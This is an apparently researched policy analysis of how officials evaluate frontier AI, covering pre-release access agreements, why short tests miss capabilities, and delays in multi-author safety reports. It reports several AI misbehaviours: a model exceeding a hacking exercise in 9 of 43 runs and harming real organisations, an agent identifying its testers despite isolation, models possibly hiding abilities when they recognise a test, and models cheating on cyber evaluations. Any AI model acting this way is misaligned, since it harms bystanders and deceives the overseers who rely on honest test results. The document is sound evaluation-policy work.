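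The companies had also identified weapons development as a risk in advance, designed tests for it and decided what they would do if the results were worrying. By contrast, OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed old records after a different incident. The 2025 disclosures are therefore a good reason to take developers' warnings seriously when they have tested for a danger, but a weaker reason to be reassured when they report nothing about a danger they may not have looked for.

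## Access to models before release

An official body that tests a model itself can look for dangers that the developer never thought to check for. To test the model before release, it needs the developer's permission, known as pre-deployment access. This access should shorten the lag, because testers no longer have to wait for the launch or for the developer's own account of the model. How much it helps depends on the terms, which developers in Britain and the United States negotiate voluntarily.

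### What an access agreement grants

An agreement has to specify which version of the model the testers get. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a later one can be noticeably more capable. They may also have a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. That version is the most useful for measuring a dangerous capability. The version customers use may refuse to answer, or a separate filter may block the question before it reaches the model, so a low score may reflect the safeguards rather than what the model can do.

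Agreements also differ in how much of the model testers can see and change. With what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the inner workings, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and may let testers train the model further on their own examples. Such training can bring out harmful abilities that testers might miss by prompting alone. With white-box access, testers can see and alter all of the model's internal calculations.

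Background information also helps testers. If they can read the developer's standing instructions to a model, they can tell whether the model failed to answer a dangerous question because it lacked the knowledge or because the developer had told it not to. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access based on its depth, the information testers receive and the time they have.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
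|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions and written reasoning | Mostly basic, such as the topics left out of the training data | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds further training and word probabilities | Adds deployment settings and a detailed account of the developer's testing methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
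| AL3 | Adds full access to internal calculations | Adds complete internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | The biggest jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers tend to get "days rather than weeks". AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, testers can run the tests they already have and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. No company appears to have given anyone more than 20 business days. These findings rest on public information, so some private arrangements may have been more generous.

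Developers have reasons to limit access before release. It takes staff time, can delay a launch and could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards. A model may also change so much during a four-week test that the results no longer describe the released version. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the risks with measures other industries use for audits, such as temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. This is plausible for AL2, since developers have already granted much of that access at one time or another. It is more of a guess for white-box access, because no outside evaluator has tried it on a closed model.

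Testing without safeguards can also endanger people who have nothing to do with the test. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer turns on internet access by default. A developer could reasonably ask about a tester's security before handing over such a model. But AISI's disclosure of the incident on 4 August also provided the kind of evidence that outside testing is meant to produce. Four weeks later, Anthropic cited recent disclosures about behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations when it raised, from "very low" to "low", its estimate of the catastrophic risk from a model acting against its developer's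 intentions.

Access terms must also settle who may publish the findings. METR (2026) disclosed its terms for assessing Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model. METR had access for 10 business days, half the European minimum, and could see the model's reasoning. It drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR told readers that the assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, supplemented by METR's own tests. That information included results on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. An outside evaluation on these terms still depends heavily on what the developer discloses.

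### The American agreements

In April 2024, the American institute agreed to share access to models with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. It announced its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, that August, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The AI Security Institute lists two joint pre-deployment evaluations from later that year, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. The o1 report by US AISI (2024) covered the number and cost of attempts, the design of the agent and the uncertainty of the results, which readers need to judge how hard the testers tried.

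On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward* (2026) describes the announcement as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

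The official release, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives some of the terms. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. If all of these came after August 2024, it averaged about two a month, which is a lot for such a small body. But NIST did not say how long testers get, how much access they have to a model's internals or who decides what to publish. Outsiders therefore can't tell which of the three levels of access American testers have.

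The arrangement became less voluntary over the summer. In June President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary process" in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. That is about 20 business days, close to the European minimum. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said later that month that no such process existed yet, but the White House was already asking the company to stagger a release. Two weeks earlier it had sent Anthropic an export control directive, so developers had seen what might happen if they refused officials' requests for access. On 4 August officials met technology leaders to finalise a review process for closed models, but it was unclear whether the government would ever publish the details, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before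 release* (2026).

### The interruption of British access

AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI, expanded a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day as CAISI. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that giving it that power would take legislation. AISI relies on the goodwill of the companies and, as became clear in 2026, of the American government.

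Access problems began in June, when the United States temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without letting AISI test it first, though it had given access to similar American organisations. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Reports then emerged that AISI would not get these models either (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*).

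Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), US officials wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners got the models. One told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", which suggests that the practice began before it was reported.

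On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) says that American developers can now give Britain early access without going against the administration. The reversal allows companies to share their models but does not require them to.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI's access to at least one company's newest models was in doubt for 40 days, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Either way, the direct effect on the lag was modest, because a time horizon that doubles every 4.5 months grows by about 9% in 17 days and 22% in 40. AISI also continued its work on new models. On 28 September it published an evaluation that found GPT-6 Astra more prone than earlier OpenAI models to unauthorised attacks on software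 suppliers in simulations.

Never testing a model can matter more than testing it a few weeks late. AISI can test most models after release, as any customer can, but this works badly for Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic sells the same model to the public as Fable 5.1, with additional safeguards that block some high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. A hacking test of Fable 5.1 would partly measure those safeguards, so AISI would have to guess what the approved partners could do with Mythos 5.1.

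The American request was not unreasonable, since a government that fears a model's hacking abilities has grounds to repair its own systems before more people get access to the model, even people who work for an ally. But while the request stood, a body that regularly publishes its research had to wait for evidence about the newest models, which went first to a body that had stopped publishing.

### Why short tests miss abilities

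Testers who do get access can still underestimate a model, partly because they limit how much computing it may use on each attempt. AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens on its short hacking tasks, a fortieth of what it allows on the simulated company network. The low limit keeps results comparable from year to year, but AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the results understate what the best models can do.

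Such limits used to have little effect on test results. The AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that earlier models soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so a bigger budget mostly prolonged their failed attempts. Recent models keep making progress when given more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the limits changes both measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve. In AISI's tests on seven benchmarks, success rates rose by up to 25 percent, and newer models gained the most, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A limit that was adequate for an older model can therefore hide much of what a newer one can do.

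Testers may also get too few attempts. They normally reach a model through a connection that the developer runs. If they use the commercial service, they share it with other customers and face limits on how fast they can send requests. Charnock and colleagues warn that these limits can prevent testers from getting statistically significant results. Cost can also limit the number of attempts. Ten attempts at the simulated network, at 100 million tokens each, can use a billion tokens. AISI ran three older models 15 times each with budgets of up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 times each with budgets of up to 100 million.

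A few attempts give only an imprecise estimate of a model's success rate. Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt was independent, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 11% to 60%. Rare successes are even easier to miss. If a model succeeds at an attack one time in ten, testers have a 59% chance of seeing no success in five attempts and a 35% chance in ten. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, relays Drew Breunig's observation that AISI got better results the more it spent, and a well-funded attacker may spend far more than the testers did.

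Some tests are also too easy to measure the best models. AISI's set of hacking tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Even with the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. Without the limit, such models fail so rarely that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. Harder tasks would help, but AISI would have to build them before a model arrived, because testers rarely have time to do so during a one-week window.

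Models can also work out that they are in a test. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed-off environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, a possibility Apollo Research raised about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown low rates of deception. It might also hide what it can do, which is the greater worry when testing for dangerous capabilities. But recognising a test does not prove that a model held back.

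Refusals and problems with software tools also lower scores. AISI found both when it reviewed 6,390 records of agents at work, according to its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Unless testers read the records, they can't tell these failures from a lack of ability. Some records run to the equivalent of dozens of pages, so a team with a few days of access may not get through many of them.

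### Leaked answers and tidy tasks

Other faults make a model look more capable than it is in practice. If test questions or their solutions have leaked into the training data, the model may repeat memorised answers. Outside testers would need to know a good deal about the data to rule this out, but Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have disclosed more about it than AL1 requires.

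Models also cheat on tests, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer illegitimately has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure, so its score is too high unless the testers notice. Cheating is hard to distinguish from skill in cyberattack tests, because finding an unintended way in is a large part of hacking.

The tasks are also tidier than real work. In a typical exercise, the target is self-contained and certain to contain a weakness, and AISI's simulated networks have no defenders. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its short tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, so some tasks may be easier or harder than their stated length suggests.

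Sceptics argue that scores on hacking benchmarks mean little because no visible harm has followed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports their observation that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of these benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about what the models can do, since safeguards, defenders and a shortage of capable attackers could each explain a few weeks without visible harm.

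A score can be too low as a measure of the model's ability and still exaggerate the danger to a well-defended bank. These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different claims. Longer access would help with both, because testers could raise the budget, repeat failed runs and check whether the successes were genuine.

### The timing of AISI's Mythos and GPT-5.5 evaluations

AISI published three sets of results on these two models within a month.

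| Model | AISI's access | Release | AISI's publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, before the announcement | 7 April, to selected partners | 13 April |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Between 13 April and 13 May | No separate launch known | 13 May |
| GPT-5.5 | Date unclear | Generally available by 30 April | 30 April |

The first case, AISI's test of Mythos Preview, is the best evidence that access shortens the lag. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, so AISI needed permission to test it. AISI got that permission and published 25 days before METR did.

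AISI was this fast partly because it had access, but also because it already had its tests, having tracked hacking abilities since 2023, and wrote about a single subject. It has also been fairly quick with models it can test without permission, such as the open-weight GLM-5.2. It had published a comparison of that model's hacking abilities by 21 July, at most about seven weeks after the model's release in June. That is slower than with Mythos Preview but much faster than an annual report.

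The GPT-5.5 case is harder to interpret. *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* (Willison, 2026) noted on 30 April, the day AISI's evaluation appeared, that the model was already generally available. If AISI started testing before the launch, early access may have saved it some time. If it started afterwards, the case shows only that AISI can test a public model quickly. Either way, early access could have saved far less time than it did for Mythos Preview, which AISI had no other way to test.

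The newer Mythos checkpoint shows how soon even a prompt assessment can become outdated. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) dates AISI's post about the checkpoint to 13 May. The checkpoint took over the simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, though with so few attempts the difference could be chance. It also completed the simulation of industrial control systems in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI's April post had correctly reported that Mythos Preview could not finish that simulation, but thirty days later this was no longer true of a model with the same name. AISI found the change because it still had access, whereas an agreement covering only one checkpoint before launch would have missed it.

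### What access cannot fix

The timing of pre-deployment access depends on the release date, but Anthropic's staff had already been using Mythos Preview for 42 days when the company announced it. If the 30-day American process had applied, officials would have received the model 12 days after the staff did. That would have been a large improvement, but only because Anthropic announced the model fairly soon after staff began using it. If a company uses a model internally for a year before release, a 30-day rule gives outsiders no access for the first eleven months, and if the company never releases the model, the rule never applies. Developers can agree to earlier tests, and CAISI's evaluations of unreleased models show that some have. Testing during training would give outsiders access even earlier.

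Access also doesn't guarantee that anyone outside government learns the results. Governments have good reasons to keep some of them private. AISI's pre-deployment tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and publishing these before developers fixed them would help attackers. Private feedback to developers can still make a model safer.

But the secrecy often covers findings that would be useful to others and of little help to an attacker. In February 2026, AISI estimated internally how quickly models' hacking abilities were growing, and it described the estimate about three months later, in the post of 13 May. CAISI's more than 40 evaluations may have kept some American officials well informed, but the *International AI Safety Report* is based on published evidence, so unpublished tests don't help keep it up to date.

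## Drafting by many authors

Most governments can't use published evidence until someone has sorted and explained it. In the largest official assessments, dozens of writers and even more reviewers do this work. Critics say that the evidence gets older during review. They also say that reviewers tone down alarming statements, so an assessment can make models look weaker than the evidence suggests, even on the day it comes out.

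Toned-down wording misleads readers in much the same way as lag, though it is not lag in the strict sense, and the staleness formula can express its effect in months. If a capability doubles every seven months and the writers describe it as half its measured level, their readers are as far behind as if the evidence were seven months older.

### What "consensus" can mean

The seriousness of either problem depends on who has final say over the wording, which the term "consensus" tends to obscure. In its strictest sense, consensus means that everyone with a right to object has approved the wording. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses this rule for its short summaries for policymakers. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*,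 point out that governments approve these summaries line by line, and consider this the IPCC's most serious independence problem.

People also speak of consensus when many experts have reviewed a text but only a few decided what went into it. A summary can also report disagreement, and everyone may accept that "experts disagree about how soon this will happen" is accurate without changing their mind.

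Whether reviewers can veto a sentence or only comment on it matters more as the group grows. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 2% chance of objecting to a sentence. The chance of at least one objection is about 48% with 32 reviewers and about 98% with the IPCC's 195 member governments. If any objection can block a sentence, hardly anything contentious will get through the larger group unchanged, whereas writers who only have to consider objections will just have more comments to read.

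Even vetoes don't always make a text milder. In a climate report, a government worried about rising seas can object to a weak sentence, and an oil exporter can object to a strong one. They may well settle on vague wording that a reader could find either reassuring or alarming.

### Who decides in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the IPCC inspired the *International AI Safety Report*. The two work differently, however. Over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition of the AI report. Its Expert Advisory Panel had 32 nominees, from 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Bengio and colleagues state that this panel "provided technical feedback only". The 29 countries do not include the United States, where most of the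 leading developers are based.

Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to 18 companies, about 30 civil society organisations, a group of senior advisers and the panel. They used the comments "where appropriate", and no government could block any sentence.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure that officials wrote for handling disputes in the first edition. The Chair and the secretariat try to get the panel to agree. If they fail, the Chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and those who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The Chair also has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording.

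The panel has some influence over the report, since IISD, a think tank that reports on international negotiations, lists shaping the scope among the panel's tasks. Although the Chair has authority over the document, the 2026 edition does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any writer or any government, according to its disclaimer.

Many people review the report, a few decide what it says, and parts of it report disagreement. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that asked whether AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20%, while "superforecasters", generalists skilled at prediction, gave it 8%. If the report had been required to give one agreed figure, readers might never have learned how far apart these groups were.

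### How much time review costs

Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025, and the report came out in February 2026. But the evidence cut-off was only two months before publication, so the newest findings were delayed by only that long. Delays after drafting are a separate problem.

Involving many experts can also add delay when one group relies on another's earlier work. The 2026 edition uses an OECD analysis of AI's future based on information available up to October 2025, so that part of the report was already a month or more behind the rest at the cut-off.

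The number of review rounds seems to affect how long a report takes more than the number of people does, because many reviewers can read a draft at the same time but rounds have to follow one another. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) shows how quickly a large group can work. Its 40 authors first met on 3 March 2026 and released the report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and over 60 virtual ones. It includes evidence from April and May, so its newest findings were about one to three months old at publication. However, the panel saved some of this time by postponing wider consultation with outside experts, a stage that the *International AI Safety Report* goes through.

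### Erring on the side of least drama

The complaint that experts tone things down comes mainly from climate science. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) examined the accusation that climate scientists are alarmist and concluded that they tend to err in the opposite direction, "on the side of least drama".

Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists value restraint, dispassion and moderation, and so demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for an unsurprising one. They add that some scientists may also fear public attacks if they sound alarmed. This is plausible, but it describes a motive, and we can only learn whether that motive distorts estimates by comparing them with what happened.

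The clearest comparison is for sea level, which the IPCC projected in 2001 would rise by an average of less than 2 millimetres a year. It actually rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than in any of the climate models that the IPCC assessed for its 2007 report. Permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, but none of the IPCC's projections included the greenhouse gases it could release as it thaws. Whatever the reason for this omission, it made the projections of warming too low.

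The record is more mixed for other projections. Brysse and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who found that the IPCC's first report had overestimated both warming and sea level rise. Taken together, the temperature projections in the next three reports were about right. The IPCC's claims about hurricanes were slightly stronger than those of a later expert review. Two of the studies that found underestimates used much of the same data, so they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they had few projections to examine and that other causes could explain the pattern.

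Herrando-Pérez (2019) later counted the terms for degrees of certainty in the physical science volume of the IPCC's fifth assessment and found the tone conservative, with "medium" as the average level of confidence. This fits the least-drama hypothesis, but cautious wording is only an error if the evidence justified more confidence. The hypothesis also doesn't give the size of the bias, so an official who adjusted an estimate upwards to correct for it could easily overcorrect.

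The argument can explain the weaknesses of AI assessments only if it is also true that large groups are more cautious than small ones. Brysse and colleagues did not test this, and the norms they describe apply just as much to a scientist working alone. If reviewers make independent mistakes in both directions, more reviewers should make a text more accurate. A bias they all share would remain, but it would not necessarily get stronger.

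It is also unclear whether AI researchers share the bias. Some of the best known warn publicly of catastrophe, and companies can gain from describing their products as powerful, so the pressures differ from those in climate science.

One choice in the 2026 report does look like erring on the side of least drama. In the list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. That is the time horizon at an 80% success rate. The horizon at 50% was about four times as long, a gap equal to 14 months of progress if the horizon doubles every seven months. The 80% figure makes sense for a company that wants to depend on an agent's work, but an attacker who can try again would learn more from the 50% figure. Still, nothing indicates that reviewers asked for the lower figure, and a single author might have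 chosen it too.

### Four futures, all plausible

The OECD analysis in the 2026 report is a better test of whether experts hedge too much. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) develops four scenarios and concludes that there is too little evidence to discount any of them. Bengio and colleagues adopted all four as plausible.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | How it could happen | Historical parallel |
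|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Current methods hit limits, or investment drops | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant on well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Larger models bring smaller gains | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Computing power keeps growing and methods keep improving | The steady growth of computing power on chips |
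| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, like a human-level remote worker | AI increasingly helps to develop AI | DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020 |

The lowest scenario is a plateau at roughly the level of late 2025, and one version of the highest is superintelligence, so only a decline in AI's abilities would clearly contradict the whole set. Hobbs and colleagues also assigned no probabilities, so nobody can later show that they gave too much weight to the wrong scenario.

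With probabilities, readers could have checked the analysis against what happened. Suppose one forecaster gives each scenario 25%, while another gives 70% to continued progress and 5% to a stall. The second will have given the actual outcome 2.8 times as much probability as the first if progress continues, but only a fifth as much if it stalls. Over many forecasts, such comparisons show whose judgement to trust.

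The same chapter of the 2026 report contains a forecast of this kind. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions. In July 2026 the UN panel reported a best score of 88% on a version that also includes harder problems. Within five months, readers therefore knew that the experts had expected slower progress. Readers could not check the four scenarios in this way, although the chapter's figures on faster progress show that forecasters were willing to give numerical estimates on such questions.

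Hobbs and colleagues can reply that they meant the scenarios to help governments check whether a policy would hold up in very different futures, not to predict what would happen. A wide range is useful for that purpose. The experts they consulted also had little confidence in their ability to predict AI progress, so precise percentages could have given a false impression of knowledge.

Each scenario is easier to refute than the set as a whole. In an annex, Hobbs and colleagues translate each one into the length of software task that AI could complete by a given year, so later measurements can show which path progress is following. In their stall scenario, gains run into fundamental limits after 2025. That already looks wrong, because the UN panel found in mid-2026 that improvement had not slowed. A stall could still happen, but it would start from a higher level of capability than the scenario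 assumed.

For these reasons, the four scenarios work well as a planning exercise but are a weak assessment of what is likely. They may justify a minor precaution, but not a measure as drastic as blocking a model's release.

The OECD paper's wide range is not good evidence against large drafting groups, because only six people wrote it. The breadth seems to come from the scenario method. Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used a similar method in July 2026, when it published five scenarios for 2030. These run from slowing progress to a take-off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), and GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* also describes them as tools, not predictions. The OECD paper also includes human-level remote workers by 2030, which a preference for least drama would have been a reason to leave out.

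### What many authors contribute

The strongest reason to involve many countries is that most have no other independent source on AI risk. The UN panel notes that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves. Such a government may distrust a document written entirely by Americans, or by people close to the developers, even if it is accurate. A shared text also gives negotiators a common starting point. The *International AI Safety Report* has a Chinese nominee on its panel but no American one, while the UN panel has two members each from China and the United States.

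Reviewers should also catch errors. It is hard to tell how many they catch, because readers can't see the corrected mistakes, but some errors clearly get through. The UN panel writes in its executive summary that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in its chapter on the economy it puts the figure at roughly 60% of employment in the United States and compares it with 1940. The panel also describes its members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where it presumably meant "unanimous". The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which had far more reviewers, still gives two different figures for the same time horizon. None of these slips is serious, but they suggest that having many reviewers does not guarantee that anyone has compared the chapters.

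A larger group should also make it harder for one school of thought to dominate. The senior advisers to the 2026 report include Geoffrey Hinton, who warns that AI could threaten humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such predictions. But the number of names can overstate the number of independent opinions. Hobbs and colleagues thank nine outside experts by name for substantial contributions. Seven of them also served the *International AI Safety Report* as Chair or senior advisers, and an eighth worked at the AI Security Institute, which helps to run that report. Bengio is also a co-chair of the UN panel, and two of its other members were senior advisers to his report. When these documents agree, it is partly because some of the same people worked on them.

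### The UN panel's first report

The UN panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and at most two can come from any one country. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that their findings are not subject to UN review or approval, so governments cannot veto them line by line as they can at the IPCC.

They did influence the content in advance, however, because the resolution that created the panel limits it to non-military matters. The panel therefore treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate where it concerns the military domain. The mandate kept that part of the subject out altogether, whereas a veto over wording might have weakened a passage on it.

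How the members settle disagreements is less clear. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and adopted a vague resolution that left the panel's working methods open. The panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel doesn't explain how it decides on content when members disagree, although documenting disagreement is part of its mandate. They want it to publish a threshold for consensus, records of its deliberations and minority views. That would take extra work, but it would let readers tell whether 39 members support a finding or only 21.

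The report also shows how uneven a group's wording can be. In one chart, the time horizon has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024, compared with every 6.6 months before. The executive summary gives only a range of four to seven months, which hides the speed-up. The panel calls progress "potentially accelerating" in one chapter but writes in another that measurements show acceleration. These inconsistencies look more like the work of different drafters than a consistent preference for caution.

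Two groups can even attach opposite warnings to what appears to be the same result. Bengio and colleagues and the UN panel both report that AI agents beat human researchers on two-hour AI research tasks but do worse on eight-hour ones. Bengio and colleagues note that the tests leave out obstacles in real research, which suggests that the result may overstate the models' abilities. The UN panel notes that models have improved since then, so the result is "a floor, not a ceiling". Both warnings are reasonable, but they could leave people who read only one of them with quite different impressions.

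The panel also reached dramatic conclusions, warning that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Tucker and colleagues think the report gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk too much prominence compared with the harms of existing systems, and they suspect this reflects the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. If they are right, group drafting made this report more dramatic.

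The co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, went further in a personal message released alongside the report. They warned that the race for competitive advantage is leading the world into risks whose scale people grossly underestimate, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment*. The other 38 members may have agreed but preferred milder language, as Brysse and colleagues would predict. Or some of them may not have been convinced, in which case omitting the warning from the joint text accurately reflected the panel's views. Outsiders cannot tell which without a public record of the panel's discussions.

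## Delay between evidence and publication

Review by many people accounts for only part of the time between the evidence cut-off and publication. Officials also have to approve the text, and someone has to remove details that could help an attacker. Developers may check findings that rest on confidential access, and governments often pick a release date to suit a summit.

### What fills the interval

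Reviewers probably do most of their work before the cut-off. The writing period for the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* ended on 5 December 2024 (Bengio, 2025). The 14 companies and 19 civil society groups that commented on the report presumably did so before then, since the writers still had to use their comments. If so, something other than review took up most of the eight weeks before publication.

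Official clearance may account for some of the delay. A French and a British minister signed a joint foreword to the report, and the British science department issued it in its own research series, but ministers could not change the findings. At AISI, part of that department, clearance presumably covers the findings too. Nobody outside government can see how long clearance takes, but AISI published its post on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, which suggests it can be quick.

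Removing sensitive details delays a report and also leaves readers with less information. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, omits the details of high-risk test tasks and compares the safeguards of two leading systems without naming either. Experts needed ten minutes to get around the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to get around the second's, but a hospital deciding which of the two to buy could not tell from the report which had the stronger safeguards.

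The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, leaves out far more because some of its evidence is secret. It publishes judgements on a fixed scale of probability ("highly likely", "realistic possibility") but discloses little of the basis for them, as in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025).

When findings come from confidential access, the developer may get to check them before publication, as Anthropic did with METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.1. Such findings can also stay private for a long time. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), AISI's chair wrote that the institute had already tested a frontier model before its release and would share more "in due course". AISI's first joint pre-deployment evaluation to name a model came out six months later, in November. It isn't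 public whether AISI or the developers wanted to wait.

Summits also give officials a reason to hold back a report that is ready early. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) appeared days before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and AISI released its first technical results in the run-up to the same summit. The January 2025 edition preceded a summit in Paris, and Bengio and colleagues published the 2026 edition shortly before one in India, where officials planned to showcase it. But a summit can also speed up the work. The interim edition took only six months, and the writers might well have taken longer without the Seoul meeting.

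Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published a full draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* for public comment in March 2025 and the final text in June.

### Eight documents compared

Only three of the eight documents below have a stated cut-off or test date. For four others, the inferred cut-off is the date of the newest model or publication they mention. This is the earliest the actual cut-off could have been, so the gap before publication may be shorter than shown.

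| Document | Evidence cut-off | Published | Gap | Notable models in the gap | Notable models in the next three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, first AI threat assessment | November 2023 (inferred) | 24 January 2024 | Up to 12 weeks | Gemini Pro | Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 |
| Bengio, interim international report | March 2024 (inferred) | 17 May 2024 | Up to 11 weeks | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 |
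| UK AI Security Institute, first technical results | April 2024 (date of tests) | 20 May 2024 | 3 to 7 weeks | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 |
| Bengio, first full international report | 5 December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 8 weeks | o3 (announced only), DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 |
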